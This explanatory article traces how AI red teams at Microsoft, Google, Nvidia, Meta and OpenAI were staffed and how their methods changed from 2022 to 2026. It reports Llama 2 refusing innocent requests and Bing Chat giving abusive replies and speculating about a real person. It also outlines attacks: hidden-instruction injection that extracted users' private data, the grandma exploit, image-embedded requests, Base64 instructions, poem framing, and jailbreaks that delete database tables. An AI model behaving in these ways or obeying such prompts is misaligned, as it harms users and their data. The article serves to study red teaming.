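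Nvidia also gave short courses to security engineers and its own customers. Rohrer reasoned that because so many AI companies used Nvidia's chips, teaching them would spread red teaming faster than Nvidia could by doing the testing itself. Nvidia had a commercial interest too, since it sells more chips if its customers' products are safe enough to keep on the market.

This movement of staff makes it hard to treat the teams as separate experiments. Nvidia's framework refers testers to the MITRE catalogue that Rodriguez and Microsoft had helped to create, and Google's report mentions the catalogue before giving its own list. Microsoft and Nvidia both settled on hackers and data scientists, but people who had made that choice at Microsoft helped make it at Nvidia, so the agreement is weak evidence that this was the best mix.

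### The summer of 2023

Nvidia described its red team in June 2023, Google in July and Microsoft in August. ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and governments were asking how companies tested such systems. That August, eight companies, including Nvidia and Google, let visitors to DEF CON attack their language models. The White House had secured promises of outside testing from the companies and helped write the challenges, according to Semafor's *Why AI companies are turning their chatbots over to hackers*. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village, told Shrivastava to expect advertisements claiming "Ours is the safest".

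A long history of red teaming had therefore become an asset, which may have affected the accounts of earlier years published that summer. Shrivastava, who spoke to the heads of the teams, dated Meta's to 2019 and Microsoft's to five years before her article, or 2018. Microsoft's own 2020 paper gives the opposite order.

The same doubt applies to descriptions of staff. The description of Microsoft's 2018 team as "a group of interdisciplinary experts" comes from the company's August post. Podcasts, conference biographies and papers from before ChatGPT are usually a better guide to who was there. They introduced hackers and data scientists to others in the same fields, so there was little reason to make the team sound broader than it was.

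## Language models reach the public and the remit widens, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outsiders to test it the same month. It released ChatGPT, which ran on an earlier model, to the public that November. Over the following year, AI red teams had to test products that their tools were poorly suited to and that could harm people who weren't attempting an attack.

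### The experts who tested GPT-4

More than 50 outside experts helped test GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI looked mainly for expertise in fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. As far as the public record shows, no company had a standing AI red team with a similar range of expertise.

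These experts found the model too hard to use before OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions, so the published findings concern tuned versions. This is a practical limit on recruiting testers for their subject knowledge, since a chemist can judge a recipe for a toxic compound without knowing how to get one from an untuned model. Shrivastava reported that testers using an early version with few safeguards got advice on making dangerous chemicals at home, help finding unlicensed guns, and a Facebook post meant to persuade someone to join al-Qaeda. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

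Most of OpenAI's testers had advanced degrees or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledged that these backgrounds had probably affected how the testers interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding testers favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

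Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Kenya, was one exception to the Western tilt. OpenAI hired him about a month before ChatGPT came out, and he tested GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4 for stereotypes about Africans and Muslims. His testing produced a list of ways to kill a Nigerian, a response that OpenAI blocked before release. OpenAI counted "lived experience" as expertise, so it could recruit someone like Gollo for both his profession and his knowledge of the people the model might insult.

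Ahmad and colleagues later described some drawbacks of relying on outsiders. Testers who see a model early may gain an advantage in their own research or business. Reading harmful material can also hurt them, so they need fair pay, informed consent and access to mental health support. As models improve, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

### When the tools broke

When GPT-4 arrived at Microsoft, the attacks that Siva Kumar's team had developed for earlier machine-learning systems no longer worked. "The tool that we had changed; actually, it broke," he told CSO Online. He said the team had to "retool completely" and rethink what red teaming an AI system meant.

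The design of Counterfit, the team's main attack tool, suggests why. Its algorithms worked best on classifiers that returned a score for each possible answer, but a chatbot usually returns only text. So the attacker has no score showing whether the latest attempt came closer to getting bomb instructions, and someone has to read the text to judge whether it is harmful.

The more mathematical attacks also typically require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't allow. They use this access to calculate gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would shift the output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often worked as well or better. In one operation, they tested a model that accepts text and images. It usually refused a typed request for help with a crime, but often complied when they wrote the request on a picture.

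Some weaknesses were also new because the models could do more. GPT-4's testers found that it could read and write Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model may therefore obey a malicious Base64 instruction that a smaller one can't understand. Siva Kumar later wrote in SC Media that smaller models are typically safer.

Members of the public were finding such tricks too. O'Brien (2023), in *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards*, described the "grandma exploit", in which users asked a chatbot to play a grandmother telling a bedtime story about how to make a bomb. This took only imagination and a free account, whereas Pearce had spent years learning enough machine learning to attack a spam filter. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, found that they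 had varied jobs and backgrounds. Formal red teams for language models "barely existed" when the interviews took place.

The older security skills still mattered because companies were connecting language models to other software, and a security specialist would know how to exploit the functions that prompting uncovered. In one Microsoft operation, the team used prompts in less common languages to discover a product's internal functions. It then planted hidden instructions that made the model write a program calling those functions, and ran the program to extract users' private data.

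### Once in 100 attempts

A conventional program normally gives the same output for the same input, so a tester who finds a flaw can usually reproduce it. A language model's answers are partly random, so it may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a security company, told CSO Online that an attack might work once, ten times or 90 times in 100 attempts.

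If a prompt has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 100 attempts on average, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of revealing the failure. A tester who makes 100 attempts will still miss it more than a third of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. It takes 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If users later send the same prompt a million times, they will get about 10,000 harmful answers.

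This assumes that every attempt is independent and that p stays the same, which is often untrue of a product in development. Microsoft noted that developers may rewrite the metaprompt, the standing instructions a product gives its model, in response to feedback. An attack that failed before the rewrite may then work. The company responded by running several rounds of testing within an operation and automating more of the work. Its AI red team eventually built a new tool, PyRIT, and used language models to attack other language models, much as DeepMind had done in 2022.

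Tests for stereotypes need repetition too. Bullwinkel and colleagues generated 50 images for each prompt when they tested an image generator for gender bias. If a generator draws men half the time, chance alone can move their share in 50 images by about 14 percentage points either way. A sample of that size is enough to detect a generator that nearly always draws bosses as men, but it could easily miss a mild preference.

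### Bing Chat before and after release

Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search engine chatbot based on GPT-4, in February 2023, a month before OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version of GPT-4. People were therefore using the model through Bing while OpenAI was still preparing it for release.

According to Microsoft, responsible AI specialists tested GPT-4, the base model, before the company developed Bing Chat. Then "dozens of security and responsible AI experts" from across the company spent hundreds of hours testing the product, in addition to the usual software security checks.

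Testing the base model shows early on what the model can do, how people might misuse it and which products it suits. Testing the application also covers everything around the model, including the filters, the metaprompt and, in Bing's case, the search engine. A test of GPT-4 alone would not reveal the risk from instructions hidden in web pages, because the model cannot read web pages on its own.

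The public soon found serious problems. Bing Chat gave abusive replies, and Microsoft had to limit how much people could chat with it. O'Brien reported that a search for Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's bias bounty, produced a profile speculating that she "loves to buy new shoes every month", along with strange claims about her looks.

The Decoder found it odd that Microsoft later presented Bing Chat as a model of thorough testing. It argued that the company had knowingly released an unsafe version, and cited reports that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to launch so early. If those reports are right, at least some of the danger was known, and more testing would not have solved the problem.

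The size of the test could also partly explain what happened. If 36 people shared 500 hours, they averaged about 14 hours each. Suppose they held 5,000 conversations and the chatbot became abusive in one of every 10,000. They would have had only a 39% chance of seeing any abuse, while the first million public conversations would have produced about 100 cases. Microsoft later listed "limiting conversational drift" among its remedies for failures of this kind. This suggests that long conversations were part of the problem, and testers in a hurry have little reason to hold many of them.

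The profile of Chowdhury is harder to excuse that way, because people often search for names and fairness testers routinely checked for gender stereotypes.

Microsoft wrote that the Bing Chat testers' findings had shaped its safeguards before release. So the testers probably found real problems, and either the fixes were too weak or managers accepted the remaining risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks, while product teams are responsible for fixing them. The Defense Science Board had warned in 2003 about red teams too far from decisions to influence them. Microsoft has not published what the testers reported or who decided that the product was ready, so the launch is better evidence of a failure somewhere in the process than of a bad red team.

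### Users who mean no harm

According to Microsoft's account of the Bing Chat test, the testers imitated both malicious users, who tried to subvert the system with security techniques, and regular users, who might receive harmful content without trying to.

Siva Kumar told CSO Online that his team, which began by imitating hostile governments, also imitates "a teenager with a potty mouth". The teenager has no special training but plenty of time, and deliberately pushes the chatbot to see what it will do. A security team could adapt fairly easily to this mild sort of attacker.

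Considering users who come to harm by accident was a bigger departure from testing for attacks. Sherrets gave the example of Air Canada, whose customer service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on the policy and the airline ended up in court, although nobody had attacked the chatbot. Microsoft's red team also tested how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. Hackers can write such a user's messages, but their training does not help them judge whether the reply would make the person feel worse.

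Considering benign users as well as attackers changed how the team organised its tests. In slides for a security conference, Bryan (2024) contrasted conventional and AI red teaming at Microsoft. Conventional operations were "double blind" and imitated real adversaries with mature tools. AI operations were generally "single blind", with tools that changed quickly and testers who could be "adversarial and benign". Surprise is useful when a test is partly meant to check whether defenders notice an intruder, which does not apply when a tester acts as a grieving customer asking about refunds.

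Testers in Google's ProFair programme had already been imitating ordinary users for years. In 2023, a team from the security side of a company began doing the same and called it red teaming.

Microsoft employees quoted in *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024) describe a gradual change. One said that responsible AI red teaming "used to be very random", but had become more sophisticated and sometimes brought in people from the wider organisation to get more varied views. Another said that a security group higher up had "dipped their toes" in testing for responsible AI harms. Microsoft's posts, by contrast, presented the merger of security and responsible AI red teaming as well established.

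### Microsoft's operations from 2021 to 2024

Bullwinkel and colleagues charted the percentages of operations that tested for security flaws and for responsible AI harms in each year from 2021 to 2024. The bars have no printed values, so the chart is a safer guide to the trend than to exact figures. The team focused mainly on application security in 2021, and a growing share of its operations in later years tested for harmful content and similar failures. It continued to test for data theft, leaked passwords and ways to run an attacker's code.

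The team also ran more operations, completing more than 80 on over 100 products by October 2024. About a quarter of the products were models on their own, and the rest were applications, assistants and add-ons built around models. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the team carried out 67 operations in 2024, citing a Microsoft document.

If both figures count the same kind of operation, and the team worked at a steady pace through 2024, it had done perhaps 30 operations in the previous three years combined. The percentages for the early years would then be based on very few operations. If it did five in 2021, for example, reclassifying one would change that year's share by 20 percentage points. The chart is still decent evidence of the direction of change, since it matches how the team described its work at the time.

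In about March 2023, shortly after Bing Chat came out, Microsoft described its AI Security Red Team as an "interdisciplinary group of security researchers, machine learning engineers, and software engineers". This description is unusually specific about what "interdisciplinary" meant. It lists no social scientists, lawyers or physicians, so the responsible AI specialists who had tested Bing Chat probably came from other departments.

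The work described in the same post was also entirely about security. The team asked what an attacker who knew nothing about machine learning could do to an AI system. It hid malware in a model file, so that an engineer who downloaded and used the model would also run the malware. Microsoft was still promoting Counterfit in that post, so the old tool still had some uses.

By August 2023 Microsoft was describing security testing as one part of a larger responsible AI red-teaming effort, and using "AI red teaming" for both. The company widened the meaning of the term in 2023, but that doesn't show that it had already hired people from new disciplines for the red team itself.

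### Meta's 350 testers

Meta used many more people to test Llama 2, the language model it released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) reports over 350 testers, drawn from employees, contract workers and outside suppliers. The group included experts in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, policy, civil rights, ethics, software engineering, machine learning, responsible AI and creative writing. Meta also sought people of different genders, ethnicities and social backgrounds.

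Shrivastava reported that about 20 of them belonged to an internal team. She wrote that Meta had hired the 350 in July 2023, but that is probably the publication date, because the researchers described several months of repeated testing. Neither account gives the number of testers from each field, so the list of eleven specialties could describe a balanced group or hundreds of contractors with a few lawyers.

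Meta gave participants definitions of the risks and a few examples, then assigned each of them to a small group that focused on one type of risk or attack. Participants tried techniques such as misspelled requests, hypothetical questions and long conversations, and rated how serious each result was on a five-point scale. They wrote some prompts in other languages, but tested only the model's English answers.

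The list of specialties includes creative writing, and testers found that genre and tone could help them get around the model's safeguards. One reported that asking for a song, story or poem reliably got early versions to produce content they would otherwise refuse. Another found it most effective to hide a harmful request in "positive, progressive, and empowering" language.

Meta measured progress by the average number of prompts per person per hour that produced a forbidden answer. For the smallest model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the model had clearly become harder for these testers to break. However, Meta used the results of each exercise in further training, so part of the gain may reflect the particular tricks they favoured. A new group with different ideas might have had more success.

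Fixing what red teams find can also make a model worse. Canton Ferrer, who still led Meta's red team, told Shrivastava that a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. As Meta added safety training, Llama 2 more often refused innocent requests that sounded dangerous. The researchers had written some of these requests to test for the problem, including one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

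### Thousands of hackers and a presidential definition

The public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023 recruited even more widely. It grew out of a workshop that March, in which community college students tried to hack an AI model. Chowdhury, by then at the non-profit Humane Intelligence, was its lead coordinator. She told O'Brien that the organisers needed thousands of people with "a wide range of lived experiences, subject matter expertise and backgrounds".

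The companies were reluctant because they feared for their reputations, but they agreed once the organisers promised to hide which model each participant was attacking. More than 2,000 people then held nearly 17,000 conversations with eight companies' models and found about 2,700 flaws.

That is about one flaw for every six conversations, but the figure is hard to interpret because the flaws ranged from a model contradicting itself to instructions for spying on someone. One participant, the AI ethics researcher Avijit Ghosh, got several models to do sums incorrectly and one to write a false news report about the King of Thailand. Participants had around eight conversations each, which left little time for anything elaborate. The event showed that people from outside the industry could find faults quickly, but it was much less suited to finding a failure that appears once in 100 attempts.

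In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined red teaming as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often with its developers' help. These could include harmful or discriminatory answers, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse.

The order's definition closely follows an older one that OpenAI had quoted in its GPT-4 report, in which red teams tried to adopt "an attacker's mindset and methods". The order kept the adversarial methods but dropped the mindset, so its definition could cover a tester who acts as an ordinary user. OpenAI had doubts about the term and wrote in March 2023 that it was looking for clearer language, partly to avoid giving people false assurance.

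The order also required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government before release, and directed the national standards agency to write guidelines for red teaming. It did not specify which professions a red team should include. President Trump later revoked the order, leaving standards largely to the industry.

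## Who is on the teams now, 2024 to 2026

In about March 2023, Microsoft described its AI red team as security researchers, machine-learning engineers and software engineers. According to Ray's article on Microsoft's news site, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, the team included a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist by July 2024. Unless the earlier description left them out, these specialists joined between those dates.

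According to the same article, Siva Kumar followed "the traditional model" in 2018, bringing together cybersecurity experts to look for weaknesses. This contradicts Microsoft's 2023 claim that the team was interdisciplinary from the start.

Another group at Microsoft, led by Forough Poursabzi, had meanwhile been studying whether AI systems could harm people, including by accident. Ray said the two groups "joined forces". But in 2024 Poursabzi still worked for Aether, the company's AI ethics group, so the merger probably meant running operations together more than moving everyone into one department.

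### How many specialists

Siva Kumar has since listed the team's specialists twice more, in April 2025 in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* and in June 2026 in an interview with CSO Online. The lists differ:

| Date | Source | Fields named |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Ray | Neuroscience, linguistics, national security |
| April 2025 | SC Media | Neuroscience, bioweapons, social psychology |
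| June 2026 | CSO Online | Psychology, linguistics, bioweapons |

The three lists may describe fewer people than they seem to. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, studied cognitive neuroscience and then worked in national security strategy, so she could account for two of the three specialists in the 2024 list. The social psychologist in the 2025 list may also be the psychologist in the 2026 list. If so, four people could account for all nine entries. But the lists only give examples, so the real number could be higher.

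Microsoft has not published the size of the team. Siva Kumar wrote in 2025 that 95% of its members spoke more than one language. If that figure is accurate to the nearest per cent, the team had at least 19 members, because 18 out of 19 rounds to 95% and no smaller team could produce that figure. The January 2025 paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues has 26 authors, though some may have worked elsewhere in the company. In a team of about 25, four specialists would be roughly one member in six. That is enough to call the team interdisciplinary, but security and machine-learning people probably still make up most of it.

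Members spoke 17 languages between them, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu. Ray had reported the same number nine months earlier, so either it had not changed or Microsoft reused the old figure. The languages matter because developers do much of their safety training in English. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, its refusals carried over from English surprisingly well. The researchers were less sure about languages with less training text, and about harms that depend on local politics or culture. A native speaker is more likely than a translation program to notice such harms.

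Siva Kumar also mentioned military veterans, former prisoners and people who had not finished college. As with Google's fairness volunteers, these examples describe the team's range of life experience rather than disciplines, since speaking Telugu does not make someone a linguist.

### From neuroscience to red teaming

Westerhoff has a degree in cognitive neuroscience from Yale and an MBA. Before joining the red team, she was a national security consultant and a strategist for augmented and virtual reality. On Microsoft Research's July 2025 podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the host said she was in charge of all the team's security and safety operations and its tests for dangerous capabilities. Westerhoff says she has no traditional security background, whereas Hyrum Anderson and Will Pearce, who ran the operations before ChatGPT, had come from security companies.

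In The AI Summit Series' *From Neuroscience to AI Security* (2025), she gave examples of what neuroscience contributes. People are very good at recognising faces with visible eyes, so she might cover the eyes in a picture and see whether a model misbehaves. Human vision also fills in the eye's blind spot from its surroundings, and models fill holes in pictures in a similar way. She described the comparison as an allegory or framework. It doesn't need to be scientifically exact, because it only has to suggest attacks that work.

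She uses her national security experience for a different problem, explaining to product teams what a flaw could lead to several steps later. Pearce had found product teams hard to impress, so someone who can connect a small error to a serious consequence is valuable even if a colleague found the error.

### A user in distress

One of the case studies by Bullwinkel and colleagues shows more clearly what a psychologist can contribute. Testers played a user in distress, for instance someone with depressive thoughts, over several turns of conversation with a chatbot, and judged whether its replies could do harm. A filter for offensive text is little help in judging this, because a polite reply with no banned words can still leave the person worse off.

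Siva Kumar's more ordinary examples in SC Media were a user whose pet has died and a user who feels unwell. The chatbot could deepen the user's distress or give bad medical advice. He argued that the testers should have experience simulating how real people act in these situations.

Realistic users with psychological conditions are difficult to simulate. In the Hanselminutes podcast episode *Why Tori Westerhoff says we should talk to strangers*, Westerhoff explained that every psychological label covers a wide spectrum and that each person's circumstances add to the variation. Her team tries not to define a test user by "the top three Google search results" for a condition. A hacker with no clinical experience might well write a user like that, and the chatbot could then pass easily because its developers have probably prepared for the most familiar phrases.

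Testers therefore need psychological knowledge both to write the user's messages and to judge the replies. In January 2025 the team was still developing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. It has since reported having a psychologist, which suggests that the need was regular enough to justify a job. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not publish how often the chatbot responded badly, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the expertise made.

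### Fifty pictures of a boss

In another case study, testers checked an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts that described people without giving their gender, such as one for a secretary standing in a conference room and talking to a seated boss. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the apparent gender of the people by hand.

A prompt about one person can reveal whom a model portrays as a secretary, but a prompt about two people of different rank also shows whom it portrays as the boss. Someone who has studied workplace stereotypes would think of writing prompts about two people sooner than most security engineers would.

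Labelling by hand may look like a waste of an expert's time when software can sort faces, but software makes mistakes that distort the result. Suppose the generator draws the boss as a man in 90% of images, and a classifier mislabels 10% of the men and 10% of the women. The share of male bosses it reports will be

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The bias now looks smaller than it is. If the classifier mislabels women in suits more often, the bias could instead look larger. People also make mistakes, but they can at least set aside an unclear picture and discuss it with a colleague.

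The method doesn't scale. At ten seconds an image, one prompt takes about eight minutes, but 100 prompts take nearly 14 hours. The team can use it for a few well-chosen prompts, but could not cover every occupation in every language.

### When the team uses outside experts

Red teams often use a language model to judge another model's answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this can work well for fairly simple risks such as hate speech but is less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In several operations neither the team nor a language model could judge the answers, so the team relied on subject-matter experts.

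By 2025, at least one kind of subject-matter expert, the bioweapons specialist, had joined the staff. Siva Kumar wrote that before Microsoft releases a foundation model to customers, his team checks that it cannot produce extremely dangerous information, such as how to spread botulinum toxin through the air. These regular checks give a bioweapons specialist steady work. A cardiologist would be useful for a medical product but have little to do between such products, which is probably why most subject-matter experts are still not on staff.

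In July 2026 Microsoft made its use of outsiders more formal with the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which Siva Kumar announced in the company's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Through EXTRA, Microsoft gave unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join operations that need their knowledge of a language, region or technical field.

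The gifts are small, if one of them is typical. Emily Tseng, who runs the Sociotechnical Safety Lab at the University of Washington, received $25,000, as Pistorius (2026) reported in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*. Eighteen such gifts would come to $450,000. The laboratories choose their own research, so the money doesn't buy Microsoft testers for a particular product. The specialist network matters more for staffing, but Microsoft did not say in the announcement how many members it has or how the company will pay them.

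In 2024 Siva Kumar spoke of giving each AI system a "one-stop-shop" check for every kind of risk. Two years later he wrote that no single internal team could fully replicate the necessary expertise, and that outsiders were in many cases "essential". Even Microsoft, which has more money than almost any other employer, does not expect to hire someone for every subject. The two statements are compatible, because one team can still collect all the findings in one place.

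Policy specialists contribute from other departments. Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, has a doctorate from an information school and previously worked with a university technology policy lab, according to the University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026). She helps write baseline security requirements for the teams that build AI. Siva Kumar thanked her for helping with EXTRA, but nothing in the profile suggests she belongs to the red team.

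### Google divides the work differently

Google's AI Red Team still works only on security. In March 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt described its "singular mission" as understanding how people who attack AI systems think. They list foreign governments, criminals, hacktivists and malicious insiders, but not ordinary users such as a grieving customer or a teenager testing how rude a chatbot can be. The trust and safety department still tests for abusive content.

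Fabian and Rosenblatt want security and AI expertise combined, and the team recruits accordingly. They told other companies' red teams not to be intimidated by AI, because many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics. They considered an attacker's mindset the most important asset, and most red teams already have one.

The difference from Microsoft is partly in how each company divides the work. Google keeps its conventional and AI red teams together under Fabian and leaves harmful content to another department. Microsoft's AI Red Team covers both security and harmful content, but Pete Bryan, its technical lead, told CSO Online that the conventional red team is a separate organisation.

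### One broad team or several specialised ones

The best argument for Microsoft's arrangement is that the same type of attack can cause different kinds of harm. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, is best known for producing offensive or dangerous text, but Siva Kumar's team has found that jailbreaks can also help an attacker delete tables from a database. If one department tests for bad text and another for damage to databases, each may assume that the other has tested for jailbreaks. A broad team also lets a product's owners deal with one group before launch and a psychologist learn what a hacker would try.

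Separate teams can examine each kind of harm in more depth. The only psychologist on a red team has no colleague who can check a doubtful judgment, whereas trust and safety departments have groups of people who handle abuse every day and have written rules for classifying it. A red team that made its own rules might disagree with the department that must enforce them. A team that covers ten kinds of harm before a launch date can also give each only a tenth of its attention, and it may focus on the failures that are easiest to demonstrate and neglect the rest.

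Microsoft's red team passes what it finds to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which assesses how serious the problem is, and others then fix it. Westerhoff compared her team to a car's indicator light, the measurement team to a full inspection, and the product developers to mechanics. This division of work suits tests for break-ins better than the gender-bias test, in which the testers had to do some measuring themselves before they had anything to report.

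Neither company has published which problems its arrangement misses, so the choice between them rests on arguments like these. A company whose main product is a public chatbot probably gains more from Microsoft's version, because much of the harm a chatbot can cause involves no attacker. A company whose products handle passwords and payments has more reason to keep its AI specialists close to its conventional hackers, as Google does.

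### Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic

In June 2026, CSO Online listed Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as companies with dedicated AI red teams. The list leaves out Meta, whose team had about 20 members in 2023. This does not show that Meta closed its team, because the article is mostly about Microsoft and its list is only one sentence long. The article confirms that Nvidia still had a team but does not name anyone on it.

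Pearce's departure from Nvidia and Mikel Rodriguez's from DeepMind are better documented. Both took experience that is hard to replace, but they stayed in the field, and their former employers may still benefit from the tools and catalogues they work on.

To test GPT-4, OpenAI had recruited outsiders from many of the fields on Microsoft's lists, and Anthropic's researchers had also seen a need for weapons specialists. The companies came to need similar experts because their models could answer similar questions. They differed more in whether they hired those experts as employees.

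### What automation does to the work

PyRIT, Microsoft's tool for attacking language models, automates much of the routine work. It supplies stock prompts and can rewrite them, for example by translating or encoding them. It can also have one language model attack another over several turns, revising each message based on the reply, and it can score the answers. Microsoft released PyRIT publicly in 2024, and in April 2025 it put many of the team's methods into an AI Red Teaming Agent for customers of its Azure cloud.

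With automated tools, one person can now run thousands of attacks that would once have required many testers, and can repeat an attack enough times to estimate how often it works. The weak point is the scoring, because it often depends on a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommended using these tools to support human testers rather than replace them.

This probably reduces the need to hire people who write large numbers of similar prompts, and increases the need for engineers who can maintain the tools and specialists who can check the scores. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) proposed a workshop on how to expand red teaming while protecting testers' expertise and well-being. One of its organisers, Bolor-Erdene Jagdagdorj, also co-wrote Microsoft's 2025 paper. The proposed topics included how to calibrate automated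 methods against experts' judgments. A psychologist might then spend less time talking to a chatbot and more time marking a sample of conversations to check the software's scores.

The mathematical side of adversarial machine learning has become less central. Researchers can use algorithms to compute strings of odd characters that get past a model's safety training when added to a prompt. Siva Kumar's team found no such strings when it searched forums where people exchange jailbreaks, and the popular jailbreaks there were written in ordinary language. Microsoft needed people who understood such algorithms to break a classifier in 2020, but by 2025 a good writer could be more useful for breaking a chatbot.

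### Agents and the return of conventional security

AI agents have also changed red teams' work. An agent is a system that uses a model to take actions, such as searching files, running other programs or paying refunds. Air Canada's chatbot could only promise a refund that did not exist, but an agent with access to the payment system could send the money. Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only when a company builds a model into a product and lets it act.

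Some of these problems are old. In another case study, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an AI application that processed videos using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used free video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file that made the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders should not be able to reach. Finding this flaw took no knowledge of machine learning, and the same file would have worked against a video service with no AI.

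Bryan told CSO Online that agents combine the risks of traditional software with those of AI, and that Microsoft's two red teams were working together more closely as a result. He expects the "AI" in "AI red teaming" to become redundant eventually. Westerhoff has similarly argued that security is expanding to include AI and that nobody is creating a separate industry.

Psychological skills still matter in that case. Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacks on AI to social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving access, which some hackers have always been good at. But talking an agent into misusing its access is only useful to someone who knows what can be done with that access, and conventional red teamers usually know that best.

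AI is also changing how red teams attack ordinary networks. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, urged them to build agents to imitate criminals who use AI. He suggested automating one step at a time, such as finding a way in or moving from one computer to the next, and then adding a program to coordinate them. He expected ransomware gangs to adopt agents first because they value speed and volume, and spies to be more cautious because an unpredictable agent could expose an operation that had taken months to prepare.

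This job differs from testing a chatbot because AI is the attacker's tool and the target may contain no AI. It requires people who understand break-ins and can build agents. Microsoft has hired some, though not for Siva Kumar's team. Taesoo Kim, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Microsoft in an interview that he had joined the company after his team won a US government competition for AI systems that deal with software flaws. He leads a new laboratory for research on attacks, and other members of the winning team also joined Microsoft.

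The largest known recruitment is also in conventional security. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reported that Microsoft was setting up an AI red team in Israel within its internal security organisation. The team already had several dozen specialists, and Microsoft was filling about 50 cybersecurity jobs there, some of them on that team. CTech did not explain how this team relates to Siva Kumar's. If that figure of several dozen is right, the Israeli team is probably larger than the team with the psychologist, the linguist and the bioweapons specialist.

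## What outside research says about who does the work

Most public information about AI red teams comes from the companies that run them. Research on the people who do the work started late. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) wrote in a proposal for a conference workshop, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, that "few, if any" researchers had investigated red teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hid the practice. Siva Kumar of Microsoft and Lama Ahmad, who led OpenAI's red-teaming efforts, were among the organisers, so people at both companies knew about the gap.

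Some of the research since then comes partly from inside the industry. Gillespie and his co-authors work at Microsoft Research, one of the interview studies below has a lead author at IBM, and the study closest to a controlled experiment comes from Google DeepMind. Researchers at these companies may understand the work better than university researchers do, but they also have their employers' interests to consider.

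### An argument from content moderation

Gillespie and colleagues state that their essay does not report an empirical study or use internal information from Microsoft. It is an argument, and much of its evidence comes from earlier research on social media moderators.

AI companies readily admit that their models will produce some harmful content, but they rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful or whether their staff are the right people to decide. Social media platforms began much the same way, with a rule of thumb that amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down". Employees who test AI products usually understand the technology, but they may have little training in languages, society, history, law or ethics, and their employers don't reward them for acquiring it. Social scientists on the team also work for the company and may have conflicting incentives. Staff may be unable to refuse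 a red-teaming assignment, and confidentiality agreements can prevent them from raising concerns in public.

The comparison with moderation is persuasive about who sets the rules, since both jobs depend on judgments about speech that vary across countries and communities. The claim about training is harder to assess because the essay doesn't count red teamers by profession. Microsoft's few specialist hires are exceptions to that claim.

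Gillespie and colleagues also describe OpenAI's GPT-4 testers as coming primarily from trust and safety and cybersecurity. OpenAI listed many more fields but did not publish how many testers came from each. If Gillespie and colleagues are right, the list made the group look more varied than it was.

### Twenty-two computer scientists

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to make a language model misbehave. The researchers found 107 suitable people by searching public collections of datasets and papers, and invited 76 of them. All 22 who accepted had a background in computer science. Fifteen were doctoral students and one was in high school.

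Only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part, compared with 19 of the other 60. At the same acceptance rate as everyone else, about five of the 16 would have agreed. A difference of two people could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence of corporate secrecy. More importantly, with only three participants from industry, the study provides little evidence about red teams inside companies.

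None of the 22 participants had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming, though some had on other projects, including one who worked with biologists on drug discovery. Several recognized that they lacked outside expertise. One said that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate, and thought that scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be natural partners. Another, who was working abroad, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different at home.

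Such decisions can spread because people who reuse a dataset often inherit its categories of harm, which the participants rarely questioned. One participant who chose prompts from an existing collection favoured illegal activities over fake news about celebrities because they seemed more serious. That ranking is reasonable, though a defamation lawyer might have disagreed.

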